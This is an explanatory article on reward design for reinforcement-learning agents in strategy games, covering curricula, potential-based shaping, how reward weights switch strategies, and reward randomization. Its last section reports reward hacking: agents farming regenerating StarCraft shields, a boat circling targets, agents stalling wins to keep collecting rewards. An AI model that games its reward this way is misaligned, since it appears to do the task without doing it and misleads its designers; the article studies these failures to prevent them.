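For the first 1,500 rounds, the runs with the potential were behind on average. The generals start only a few steps apart at that stage, so an agent can win by walking to the enemy. Rewards for land and army may distract it from doing so, although the experiment did not test this explanation. Between rounds 2,500 and 6,000, the runs with the potential were ahead for every seed.

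After 48 hours, the agents trained with the potential led by an average of 93 points, but the lead varied widely between seeds. It was 152 and 219 points for two seeds, and +2 and −1 for the other two. Two of the win/loss runs had therefore caught up and two had not, and four seeds are too few to tell how often a longer run would catch up. Straka and colleagues expect the gap to shrink further with more training. Their final agent was trained on about 15 times as much gameplay as these runs, but they did not train a version with the potential at that scale.

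This comparison gives a better estimate of how much a potential helps than either the 71.9% or the 22–1. It suggests a substantial head start for someone with a day or two on one GPU. But the agent here already has another way of finding its first wins, so the comparison doesn't show how much a potential would help in a game where the agent has none.

### Starting close to a win

The other way to find first wins was a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that get harder as the agent improves. Training on full-size maps from the start was ineffective, so Straka and colleagues first placed the generals 2 to 6 steps apart, then 4 to 8, 6 to 13, 11 to 17 and finally 17 to 28. The agent moved to the next range once it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that played at random.

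By a rough calculation, an army that moves in a random direction each turn has a 1 in 256 chance of following a particular 4-step route, and about a 1 in 17 billion chance of following a particular 17-step route. Detours improve the odds in both cases, but the short distance still makes an accidental win realistic. Once the agent knows how to finish a game from 4 steps away, it has to discover only the extra steps at the next distance. Because the ranges overlap, each new stage also includes some distances the agent has already practised.

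A curriculum changes where the agent starts but not what it gets rewarded for. The designer doesn't have to weigh captured land against a win, and the agent has no reward to collect other than the one for winning. But the best strategy in the early stages differs from the best strategy in the full game. When the enemy general is four steps away, it makes sense to attack immediately rather than save up for a castle. The final stage must therefore use the real starting positions and last long enough for the agent to unlearn such habits.

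The method works only if the designer can choose the game's starting position. In microRTS, a designer could start the game on a very small map, or place a few soldiers next to an enemy with only one building left.

Experiments with the strategy game Lux show what can happen without intermediate rewards. Two teams send workers to gather resources and build city tiles, which need fuel to survive each night, and the team with more tiles after 360 turns wins. *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) compared five training schedules on maps of 12 by 12 cells. The opponent was the program that had won a public Lux competition.

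| Rewards, in the order of training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Win/loss only | About 0% |
| Intermediate rewards only | About 50% |
| Intermediate rewards, then win/loss | About 70% |
| Intermediate rewards, then final difference in tiles | 85% |
| Intermediate rewards, then final difference in tiles, then win/loss | Over 90% |

The agent received intermediate rewards for gains in workers, city tiles, research and fuel. In the next phase, it received a reward only at the end of the game, equal to the square root of the difference in tiles and negative if it was behind. An agent that finished 9 tiles ahead received a reward of 3.

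With the win/loss reward alone, the agent hardly learned any basic skills. In Lux, a team has to gather resources, build and deliver fuel before its decisions can much affect the final count, and the result gives little guidance about any one of those steps. The trouble was probably this rather than a lack of finished games, since every game ends by turn 360. The agent that trained only on intermediate rewards stopped improving at about 50%, so those rewards were useful early in training but not as the final objective.

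*FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting games, reports that its standard algorithms failed to learn good play from match results alone. The benchmark adds a frequent reward, chosen so that a policy that wins more often also earns more reward on average.

Chen and colleagues found that training on small maps can help an agent learn to play on large ones. After they moved their trained agent from 12-by-12 to 32-by-32 maps, it reached a 90% win rate within one to two million more games. An agent trained from scratch on the large maps won only 20% of its games after 1.6 million. The simulation also ran 2.5 times as fast on the small maps, and the network updates ran five times as fast. But the agent had learned its basic skills from intermediate rewards before the move, so the experiment does not show that small maps could have replaced those rewards.

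### Learning from human games first

Training first on recorded human games is another way to get past the initial random play. An agent that starts by imitating people already knows how to gather, build and attack, so it wins some games from the first day of self-play. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, an agent trained on human games and then with only the win/loss reward beat the purely imitative agent 68.8% of the time. The potential was used instead to make an already competent agent less reckless.

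Human games matter more in StarCraft II, where a useful plan can require a precise sequence of orders over thousands of steps. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, an agent that began by learning from human replays and reached the game's top league. The researchers illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so it will go back to ground units before it learns what aircraft can do.

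In a simplified version of the training, run on one map, an agent trained without human games reached an Elo rating of 149, below the 418 of the easiest bot that comes with the game. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning that started from the imitating agent reached 1,020. Adding objectives that kept the agent close to human play raised the rating to 1,540. A good starting policy was thus worth hundreds of points, but reinforcement learning added only 84 more without those objectives.

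Imitation needs many good recordings, and *Artificial Generals Intelligence* had to discard 95% of its collection. The agent can also pick up the habits of the people it copies. If no human games exist, a designer can record games between scripted bots, but the agent will then start with the bots' habits.

### Choosing between the rewards

These results favour starting with the win/loss reward and adding intermediate rewards only if the agent fails to learn or there is too little computing power. The most obvious obstacle is that games may rarely produce a winner. A designer can check this before training by having the starting policy play itself a few thousand times on the real map and counting the games that someone wins. With batches of 500 games, a winner in 1% of games gives the agent about five results to learn from per batch, while a winner in one game in 100,000 gives it about one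 result every 200 batches. No experiment has established an exact threshold, but an agent in the second situation clearly needs help.

Closer starting positions, smaller maps or recorded games can help the agent learn without changing the win/loss reward. The discount factor also needs checking. If discounting reduces the value of a win at the end of a typical game to less than a few percent at the start, the opening will be hard to learn no matter how many games the agent wins.

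Intermediate rewards are needed if none of these aids is available, or if the agent keeps finishing games without learning the basic skills, as in Lux. A potential-based reward is safer if the skill can be expressed as a property of the position. Otherwise, the designer has to use ordinary rewards for events and should plan to finish training on the game result.

When the win/loss reward already works, the decision depends mainly on the computing budget. In Generals.io, adding a potential-based reward raised the agent's rating by about 150 Elo points after a day of training on one GPU, so it is a good choice for a short project. Learning only from the moves with the largest advantages gained about as much in the same time, and averaging the network's parameters adds almost no computation. Neither method requires knowledge of the game or risks rewarding the wrong thing, so both are worth trying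 before a potential-based reward.

For a long project, a short trial is a better guide than results from another game. The designer trains several agents with only a win/loss reward and several with intermediate rewards added, using the same hardware and seeds. The two groups are regularly tested against each other and against opponents that neither has trained with. Each reward needs at least four seeds, because results varied widely between seeds in Generals.io. The trend matters more than which group is ahead at the end of the trial. If some of the win/loss agents have already caught up, the full run can probably do without intermediate rewards. If they still win almost no games while the other group improves steadily, more computing alone is unlikely to help.

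## How different weights lead to different strategies

Researchers have varied rewards to see how play would change. In some experiments, a new weight led rivals to cooperate, or a mobile defender to hardly move. In others, an extra reward for attacking did not make the agent attack more. The results differ partly because training favours the plan with the highest total reward, so a new weight changes the agent's strategy only if it changes which plan that is.

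### Why a small change can switch the plan

Take an invented game in which a win pays 10, a loss costs 10 and each harvested resource pays w. The agent can follow one of two plans. A rush wins 90% of games and harvests 5 resources, while an economic plan wins 70% and harvests 45. Without discounting, their expected totals are:

Rush: 10 · (0.9 − 0.1) + 5w = 8 + 5w

Economy: 10 · (0.7 − 0.3) + 45w = 4 + 45w

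The totals are equal when 40w = 4, so the switching point is w = 0.1.

| w | Rush | Economy | Resources harvested by the better plan | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 8.25 | 6.25 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.09 | 8.45 | 8.05 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.11 | 8.55 | 8.95 | 45 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 26.5 | 45 | 70% |

Raising the weight w from 0 to 0.09 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.09 to 0.11 multiplies the harvest by nine and lowers the win rate by 20 percentage points. Raising it further to 0.5 has no additional effect, so a designer who tried only 0.11 and 0.5 would conclude that the weight hardly matters.

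On a graph of total reward against w, the weight on each harvested resource, each plan is a straight line whose slope is the number of resources it harvests. The best plan at any w is the highest line at that point. As w rises, a steeper line can overtake a flatter one, but not the reverse. So against fixed opponents, an agent that always found the best plan would never harvest less as w rose. If a trained agent does harvest less, either it has not found the best plan or something else has changed, such as its opponents.

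*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) uses a model to predict how much of each rewarded feature will follow from each of a player's possible movements, then uses weights to combine these predictions into one value. In one situation, raising the third weight from 0.2 to 1.0 changed the best movement from backward-right to forward-right. The model stayed the same, so only the weight can explain the change.

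Over a whole game, behaviour can shift more gradually, because a game contains many decisions and each has its own switching point. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained to play Horizon Forbidden West, an action game about fighting robot animals. The network receives the weights of 18 style rewards as an input, so a user can change them after training. As the weight for fighting at close quarters rose, the agent did a larger share of its damage at close quarters, and its win rate fell from almost 100% to about 40%. The results form a curve with many points between the extremes. If the curve averages over the 19 types of enemy, as the main results do, it may hide sharper switches at different weights for different enemies.

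Training also makes the switch between strategies less sharp. Near the weights where rushing and the economic plan get about the same reward, luck in the first few games can decide which one the agent learns. An agent that already rushes may keep rushing after the economic plan has become better. If it produces a few extra workers but still attacks early, it weakens the rush without gaining much from the workers, so the first steps towards the better plan reduce its reward.

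### Compromises that no weight can produce

Suppose the invented game has a third plan that wins 78% of games and harvests 25 resources. It wins more often than the economic plan and harvests more than the rush, so a designer might well prefer it. Its expected total is 5.6 + 25w. At w = 0.1, this is 8.1, while the other two plans each earn 8.5. The rush earns the most at lower weights and the economic plan earns the most at higher weights, so no value of w makes the compromise the best plan.

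Plotting each plan's expected result against its harvest shows why. At 25 resources, the straight line between the rush and the economic plan is at a result of 6, and the compromise is below it at 5.6. Only plans on the outer edge of the plotted points can maximise a weighted sum, so no weight makes the compromise the best plan. If the compromise won 82% of games, its result would be 6.4, above the line, and it would be the best plan for weights between 0.08 and 0.12.

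The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that weighted sums find only the convex part of this frontier, the part that bulges outwards. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), which trades off safety, time and energy for lorries, uses the term "convex coverage set" for a minimal set with one best policy for each weighting. A policy in this set is still easy to miss if it is best only for a narrow range of weights. A designer who tried 0.05 and 0.2 would not find the improved compromise. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) warns of a similar problem with methods that sample weightings.

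An agent could also choose at random between the rush and the economic plan at the start of each game. It would win 80% of games and harvest 25 resources on average, which beats the 78% compromise. But no single game would look balanced. A designer who wants balance in every game has to change the form of the reward:

- **Cap the term.** If only the first 25 resources pay, the economic plan earns 4 + 25w and the compromise 5.6 + 25w. The compromise is then the best of the three for any w above 0.12.
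- **Set a minimum.** Liu (2024), in *C-MORL*, fills gaps in the frontier by maximising one objective while requiring the others to exceed a threshold. In the example, the agent could maximise its wins while harvesting at least 20 resources in every game. If the minimum applied only to the average, the agent could meet it by alternating between the two extreme plans.
- **Reward closeness to a target.** Capobianco and colleagues did this with a simulated walking figure, whose reward depended on matching a requested step length.

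In a game, the frontier also depends on the opponent, as *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) points out. If a more aggressive opponent cut the economic plan's win rate to 40% and changed nothing else, the switching point would rise from 0.1 to 0.25. An agent trained with a weight of 0.2 would then play economically against the original opponent but rush against the more aggressive one.

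### Changing the reward for single events

Weighting goals scored and conceded equally can produce aggressive play. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one agent gained 1 point for scoring a goal, lost 1 point for conceding a goal, and lost a third of a point for a fault. It kept its mallet near the centre of the table and readily tried to intercept the puck, which was risky. The designers labelled this reward "aggressive" and made their "balanced" reward slightly more defensive.

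Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, compared several rewards for a simulated boat that defends a flag against one attacker. The defender scores 2 points for tagging the attacker before it grabs the flag and 1 for tagging it afterwards. It loses 1 point when the attacker grabs the flag, 2 when the attacker gets it home, and 2 for leaving the field. The basic reward is these points multiplied by 50. The researchers then added three rewards:

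- a tag reward for getting close to the attacker
- a boundary penalty for getting close to the edge of the field
- an energy reward for standing still or repeating the last action, with a penalty for changing speed or direction

The paper cites the formula for potential-based rewards, but the functions it gives reward the boat's distance or action directly at each step. They can therefore change which strategy is best.

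Each defender trained against one of two scripted attackers. The easy one always follows the same route, while the hard one tries to avoid being tagged. With the boundary penalty, the defender stayed in a smaller area, which worked well against the easy attacker because it stays near the middle, but left gaps for the hard one. Against the hard attacker, the defender learned faster with the tag reward. When the researchers combined the two rewards, the defender often left the field, which they could address by giving the boundary penalty about twice the weight of the tag reward.

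In further tests with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, they made the tag reward or the boundary penalty three times as steep and mapped where the defender spent its time. With the steeper tag reward, the defender played forward, waiting at the border of its zone and tagging the attacker as soon as it crossed. It played deep when the boundary penalty was steeper, staying near its flag and stopping more often.

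The energy reward had the clearest effect. Against the hard attacker, the defender learned to wait almost motionless beside its flag, let the attacker grab it, and tag the attacker on the way out. This saves energy but scores badly, because the defender loses 1 point for the grab and gains only 1 for the tag, while an earlier tag would have earned 2. Its score was 50–60% lower than with the other rewards. Kliem and Dasgupta still conclude that an energy reward can work without significantly reducing performance, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. They also found that a different setting of the energy reward made the defender move more and score better, but use more energy.

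Against the easy attacker, most defenders collected the energy reward without changing their play, because the best plan was already to stop on the attacker's route and wait.

### Training under many weightings

Changing the weights can also uncover strategies that are good under the original reward but hard to learn with it. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explains this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Each gets 4 if both choose the stag and 1 if both choose the hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter loses 10 and the other gets 3.

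If the partner chooses the stag with probability p, choosing the stag yields an average reward of 4p − 10(1 − p), and choosing the hare yields 3p + (1 − p). The stag is better only if p is above 11/12. An untrained partner chooses it about half the time, so the stag averages −3 and the hare 2, and both agents learn to hunt hares. If the loss of 10 is changed to 0 during training, the stag is better when p exceeds 1/2, so the agents are far more likely to learn to cooperate. If they do, neither agent gains by switching to hares when the original reward returns, because p is now close to 1.

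Tang and colleagues turned this into a general method, reward randomization:

1. Pick many sets of weights at random.
2. Train a separate pair of agents with each set.
3. Test every pair with the original reward.
4. Take the best pair and continue its training with the original reward.

In the stag hunt, trying N random sets of payoffs provably finds the cooperative solution with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6^N, which is more than 99% for ten sets.

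They also tested the method on a two-player version of Agar.io, in which players grow by eating smaller cells. Two players can trap prey more easily together, but the larger one can eat its partner. The researchers varied the bonus for eating the partner and how far the players shared their rewards. The table shows averages per game over three training runs, for a version without a penalty for losing mass:

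| Training reward | Score under the original reward | Attacks on the partner | Prey caught together | Prey caught alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Half the bonus for eating the partner, shared rewards | 4.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No bonus, shared rewards | 5.1 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| No bonus, separate rewards | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| No bonus and separate rewards, then original | 8.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

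With the original reward, the players learned to hunt separately. Without the bonus for eating each other, they learned to hunt together, and further training with the original reward then raised their score to 8.9. Some apparent attacks were cooperative. With the full bonus and shared rewards, the smaller player waited in a corner for its partner to eat it.

Results also varied randomly under the same weights. With half the bonus and shared rewards, the standard deviation of joint catches was 0.6, as large as the average. In Monster-Hunt, a simpler game in which two agents have to catch a monster together, one set of weights usually led the agents to stand together and wait for the monster, but occasionally led them to meet and then chase it, which was the best strategy.

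In both games, the two players can gain together. In a two-player game that one side wins and the other loses, no equilibrium is better for both players than another, but different weights can still provide a wider range of training opponents. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes an early version of the StarCraft II agent that used extra objectives for this purpose. Its agents played each other in a league, each with its own objective. One might have to beat a particular competitor, while another had to beat many competitors and build more of a certain unit. The system adjusted these objectives during training.

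Early in the league, agents favoured risky rushes. Later agents strengthened their economy with extra workers, or sacrificed two flying units to disrupt the enemy's economy. DeepMind does not report which objective produced which strategy, or what the agents would have learned without those objectives. The opponents also improved during the 14 days of training, which alone could have made the rushes less successful.

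The later AlphaStar that reached the game's top league used human strategies instead. Vinyals and colleagues gave its main agents extra rewards for matching the build order (the first 20 units and buildings) from a randomly chosen human game, and for matching the full list of what that player built during the game. Each reward was active with a probability of 25%. In the simplified test described earlier, adding the human strategies raised the agent's rating from 1,400 to 1,540. The network also received the chosen strategy as an input, so the gain did not come from the extra rewards alone. Apart from these rewards, the types of agent in this league differed only in which opponents they faced, when copies of them joined the league, and how often they restarted from the imitation-trained network.

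### When the reward does not change play as expected

Clemens Winter trained agents for CodeCraft, a small real-time strategy game about building and fighting with drones, and describes them in *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A player's score, S, is the total cost of its drones, adjusted for damage. At each step, the agent receives the change in this quantity:

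2·S_self / (S_self + S_opponent) − 1

The agent gets a reward of 2 for winning, and smaller rewards for building drones and destroying enemy drones. If each player's drones are worth 100 in total, building a drone worth 20 earns about 0.09 and destroying an enemy drone worth 20 earns about 0.11. A drone that gathers resources counts as much as a combat drone of the same cost.

Nearly all the agents attacked immediately with fast combat drones and invested little in gathering resources, although such a reward might be expected to encourage a large economy. The formula may partly explain this. Without discounting, the changes add up to the final balance of forces, so, unlike with the microRTS rewards, an agent cannot collect more by prolonging the game. Winter suspects that either the training failed to discover slower strategies or the game does not favour them. In Generals.io, by contrast,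 the potential used in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* moved the agent from aggression towards seeking material advantage.

Winter also trained eight agents with only the reward for winning. They learned to play but were less capable than the eight trained with the full reward.

Changing the game's costs had a clearer effect on which units agents chose. During training, the software made overused drone parts more expensive and neglected ones cheaper, then gradually brought the costs back towards normal. Agents trained this way tried many more types of drone. Agents trained without the cost changes did about as well against weak opponents but much worse against an older agent whose army countered theirs. Both groups used the same reward formula, so a designer who wants more varied armies does not necessarily need to reward variety.

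Leenders and colleagues tested more directly whether the rewards for following commands had changed how their microRTS agent played. They took one trained agent and played 134 games against three opponents. In the middle of each game, they gave it either a standard set of commands or the same set with one command changed:

| New command | What they measured | Standard commands | New command |
|---|---|---|---|
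| Grow the economy | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| Produce heavy units | Share of heavy units in the new army | 0% | 100% |
| Attack | Army's position, from 0 (own base) to 1 (enemy base) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| Harass with workers | Share of workers in the enemy half | 10.9% | 8.8% |

The first two commands changed the agent's play, and the last two had no measurable effect. The size of the reward does not explain the difference, since the agent earns 12 for carrying out the attack command and only 4 for the growth command. More likely, the agent often met the conditions for the attack reward in its normal play, so the reward added about the same amount whether or not the agent changed its plan, as the energy reward did against the easy attacker.

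The result for heavy units is weaker evidence about rewards than it looks, because Leenders and colleagues also trained part of the network directly to produce the requested units and built in a preference for them. They did neither for the growth command, although the network received it as an input.

### Opponents, maps and random seeds

A difference between two agents may come from the weights, but also from their opponents, their maps or chance. The experiments separate these causes to different degrees:

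| Study | Training runs | What stayed the same | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kliem and Dasgupta | No repeated runs mentioned | Field and scripted attacker, within each comparison | Chance |
| Tang and colleagues | 3 per experiment | Rules of the game | Chance, and a partner that learns from the new reward too |
| DeepMind | One league | Map | Different opponents and objectives at the same time |
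| Winter | 8 per reward | Map and opponents used for testing | Different opponents in self-play |
| Leenders and colleagues | 1 | Trained network, map and opponents | Direct training to produce certain units |
| Capobianco and colleagues | 5 | Enemies and locations | Learning many styles in one network |

To measure how much training on other styles can matter, Capobianco and colleagues compared their general agent with specialists that trained on only one style. When asked to do damage with electric shocks, the general agent won 99% of its fights and did 41% of its damage with shocks. The specialist won only 71% but did 56% of its damage with shocks. Both agents were rewarded for the same style, but the specialist had not practised the others.

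Self-play makes the effect of a weight especially hard to isolate. If a higher reward for harvesting makes the agent more peaceful, its opponent becomes more peaceful too, which makes a large economy safer. The agent may then harvest more because of both the higher reward and the greater safety. Testing the finished agents against the same bots does not separate these causes, because the agents have already learned from different opponents. A designer can instead train an agent with each weight against the same fixed set of opponents. If the difference in play disappears, it probably depended on how the self-play opponents had changed.

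The designer should also look at the results of each training run, not only their average. Near the switching point in the example, agents in half the runs might harvest 5 resources and agents in the other half 45. The average of 25 would look like a balanced strategy that none of the agents had learned.

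## Unintended strategies from misspecified rewards

Changing a weight can produce the strategy the designer wanted, but it can also make a different strategy the most rewarding one. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the behavior that earns reward and the behavior the designer wants. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent collects a lot of reward through such a mismatch without doing the intended task.

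Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, most of them directly from the researchers involved. They trace reward hacking to two overlapping sources: rewards for the wrong behaviour, and gaps in a game or simulator that let the agent bypass the task. Both occur in strategy games. Agents also sometimes get stuck on the easiest rewards, even though the reward as a whole seems to favour better play.

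### The Action Guidance experiments

The Action Guidance study (2020) by Huang and Ontañón gives the clearest comparison in microRTS. They trained agents on three tasks on a 10-by-10 map. Each task had one reward for the actual goal and one composite reward:

| Task | Reward for the goal | Composite reward |
|---|---|---|
| LearnToAttack | +1 for each valid attack order | The same, plus a reward for moving the nearest unit closer to the enemy base |
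| ProduceCombatUnits | +1 for each combat unit | +7 for each combat unit; +1 for each harvest, return of a resource and building |
| DefeatRandomEnemy | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | +5 for a win; +7 for each combat unit; +1 for each harvest, return, worker and attack; +0.2 for each building; a small reward for getting closer to the enemy base |

The opponent in the last task picked its orders at random, but was five times as likely to attack, harvest or return a resource as to do anything else.

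Action guidance is meant to produce an agent that learns as fast as one with a composite reward but ends up pursuing the goal itself. It trains two agents on the same games. The auxiliary agent learns from the composite reward, and the main agent learns only from the reward for the goal. At first the auxiliary agent chooses 95% of the moves, so the main agent learns from games in which an army gets built, which it would hardly ever manage alone. Later the auxiliary agent's share falls steadily.

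The main agent has to learn from moves that an auxiliary agent chose. The training program therefore multiplies each move's effect on the main agent by the main agent's probability of choosing that move divided by the auxiliary agent's probability of choosing it. If the main agent would have made a move 10% of the time and the auxiliary agent 50% of the time, this ratio is 0.2. PPO's usual limit on the ratio keeps any single update small.

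Huang and Ontañón tried three schedules. With long guidance, the auxiliary agent kept its 95% share for 2 million steps and lost it over the next 7 million. With short guidance, these periods lasted 800,000 and 1 million steps. With permanent guidance, the share fell only to 50%. They also tested a variant that skips the update whenever a batch of games contains no reward at all. The table shows the average over ten training runs, measured by the reward for the goal, and the standard deviation between runs:

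| Training | LearnToAttack | ProduceCombatUnits | DefeatRandomEnemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 3.30 ± 5.04 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Goal reward only, with skipping | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Composite reward | 10.00 ± 0.00 | 9.57 ± 0.30 | 0.08 ± 0.17 |
| Long guidance | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 8.31 ± 2.62 | 0.11 ± 0.35 |
| Long guidance, with skipping | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 6.96 ± 4.04 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |
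| Short guidance | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 2.95 ± 4.48 | −0.06 ± 0.04 |
| Short guidance, with skipping | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.48 ± 0.51 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Permanent guidance | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.67 ± 0.17 | 0.40 ± 0.37 |
| Permanent guidance, with skipping | 10.67 ± 0.12 | 9.36 ± 0.35 | 0.30 ± 0.42 |

Without intermediate rewards or guidance, agents learned almost nothing in the two harder tasks. In LearnToAttack, some of them got lucky. The average score was 3.30 with a standard deviation of 5.04, which is what three runs scoring 11 and seven scoring 0 would produce.

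The composite reward worked well in the first two tasks but poorly in the full game, where its average result was 0.08, compared with 0.52 for long guidance with skipping. A result of 1 would mean winning every game. The runs varied so much that the ranking of the guided versions is uncertain. Skipping had no consistent effect, since long guidance did better with it in the full game but worse with it in ProduceCombatUnits.

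### Rewards that an agent can collect again and again

In DefeatRandomEnemy, a typical agent with the composite reward trained workers, built barracks, produced combat units and attacked the enemy. It still had not won at tick 6,000, whereas a typical main agent from the guided training was about to win at tick 440. The composite reward gave 5 for a win and 7 for a single combat unit, so the agent had little incentive to end a game in which it could keep collecting rewards. This is consistent with the earlier comparison of a rush with a long draw.

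The main agent received the same reward for a slow win as for a fast one, but discounting made faster wins more valuable. The software lets an agent give an order once every ten ticks, so tick 440 comes after 44 decisions and tick 6,000 after 600. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for winning is worth 0.64 at the start of the game if the win comes at tick 440, and 0.002 if it comes at tick 6,000.

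The weak opponent also made delay cheap, since it seldom punished a player who left it alone.

Some agents trained with the composite reward learned a worker rush instead of stalling, while others concentrated on harvesting and production. Huang and Ontañón think that very different strategies earned similar amounts of composite reward, and in an online account of the study they blame the "brittleness of reward shaping". The main agents with long guidance and skipping almost always learned the worker rush. A designer who had trained only one agent with the composite reward might have seen a rush and concluded that the reward was sound.

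The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small StarCraft II battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy's hit points or shields, but the shields of one faction, the Protoss, grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents spared Protoss units they could have killed, waited for the shields to recover, and damaged the shields again to collect the same reward.

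Suppose an enemy has a regenerating shield of 50 points, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each point of damage. The agent then gains 50 each time it depletes the shield and lets it recover, but killing the enemy ends these rewards. If the agent also lost 1 for each point the enemy recovered, each cycle would yield a net reward of zero, apart from the effect of discounting.

Similar loops occur outside strategy games. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored on average 20% higher than human players. In a 2021 competition for the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of trying to complete the game.

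In all three games, the rules restore whatever the agent is rewarded for damaging or destroying. A strategy-game designer can check for this in advance. For example, if an enemy base keeps producing workers, an agent rewarded for each attack has a reason to leave the base standing. This example is inferred from the rules of microRTS, not taken from a reported case.

Leenders and colleagues limited repeated rewards for obeying commands. After their software rewards a success, it withholds further success rewards for the same command for 120 ticks. This limits how often the agent can collect the reward, but a 2,000-tick game still has room for about 16 rewards, so a cap on the total or a potential function would be a stronger safeguard.

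Rewards for exploration can have the same fault. An agent playing Pokémon Red received a reward whenever the screen looked new. It soon stopped exploring and stayed in a part of the first town where animated water, flowers and characters kept changing the picture. Its designer fixed this by requiring a larger difference between screens. A scouting reward in a strategy game could fail the same way, because moving enemy units constantly change what the agent sees. Rewarding each map cell only the first time the agent sees it would avoid this.

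### Easy rewards first

In ProduceCombatUnits, the agents with the composite reward harvested every resource on the map before producing combat units. A typical one had three combat units at tick 1,410, while a guided agent had three at tick 890 because it harvested and produced units at the same time. Huang and Ontañón point out that professional players also do both at once, and that an agent with no army is defenceless against an early attack.

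The results table does not show this difference. Agents with the composite reward produced 9.57 units on average, and those with short guidance and skipping produced 9.48. The two groups differed in when they produced their units, and this task had no enemy that could exploit the delay.

The weights do not obviously explain the delay, since the agent received 7 for a combat unit and only 1 for a harvest. Discounting also favoured early production, because the gap of 520 ticks between the two examples is 52 decisions, which reduces the value of a reward of 7 to about 4.2. Once the agent has a barracks and enough resources, ordering a unit takes one decision and delays the next harvest only slightly. By this estimate, harvesting everything first brought the agent less composite reward than the better build order would have, so it had probably failed to find the best plan under its own reward.

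Huang and Ontañón offer an explanation that fits this estimate. Rewards for harvesting and returning resources are easy to find, so the agent learns to collect them first. It looks for another source of reward only when the mines are empty. PPO reinforces this behavior, because each rewarded harvest makes harvesting more likely in similar positions and leaves fewer occasions to try something else. Raising the weight of combat units might therefore not help much, because the agent would first have to produce some early to learn that doing so brings more reward.

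Guidance from the auxiliary agent could pass this habit on to the main agent. With short guidance and skipping, the main agent's results dropped visibly between 1 and 2 million steps, while it was abandoning the auxiliary agent's build order, and then recovered. With long guidance and skipping, the main agent kept the bad build order and harvested everything before producing combat units, as the agents with the composite reward did. It had learned for millions of steps from games in which combat units appeared only after the mines were empty.

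Shortening the guidance does not always solve this problem. In DefeatRandomEnemy, agents with short guidance did no better than those with none. They needed more guidance to find wins in the full game, but that also exposed them more to the auxiliary agent's habits. A main agent that never receives the composite reward can therefore still inherit a strategy shaped by that reward through the games it learns from.

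### A score that rises without winning

StarCraft II calculates a score for each player during the game and shows it on the final screen. Vinyals and colleagues made this score available as a reward when they introduced the game as a research environment in 2017. The score adds up the player's stored resources, completed research, and units and buildings, including those under construction. The agent's reward at each step is the change in this score.

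Mining raises the score, and losing a unit or building lowers it. Spending leaves it unchanged, because a new soldier counts for as much as it cost. Destroying enemy units adds nothing, so an attack cannot raise the score directly, but it can lower it if soldiers die.

Vinyals and colleagues trained some agents on this score and others on the win/loss reward, against the game's easiest built-in opponent. They tried three kinds of neural network and made 100 training runs of 600 million steps for each method. No agent won a game with either reward, and most agents trained on the score let their first workers keep mining and built no more units or buildings.

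This result is weaker evidence against the score than it seems. Training more workers would have raised the agents' score, because the workers would have mined more resources. The agents were also tested on a small exercise that rewarded only collecting resources. Only the best agent learned to produce extra workers in that exercise, and it averaged 3,978, compared with 6,880 for a novice human player. The agents therefore had trouble learning to expand an economy even when the reward matched the task exactly.

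*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) provides a better test, because its agents could win. The researchers simplified the game by letting the agent choose from ready-made sequences of orders taken from expert games. Every eight seconds, a controller selected either a base policy or a combat policy to act. The agent used only two types of combat unit and played on a small map, in games limited to 15 minutes.

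Researchers compared the built-in score with their own reward at difficulty level 2 and found that a higher score did not always mean a higher win rate. While raising its score, the agent could ignore a chance to attack the enemy base and miss its best opportunity to win. The mismatch was most noticeable at low difficulty levels. Weak opponents probably make it worse by leaving the agent alone, so its score keeps growing without a victory.

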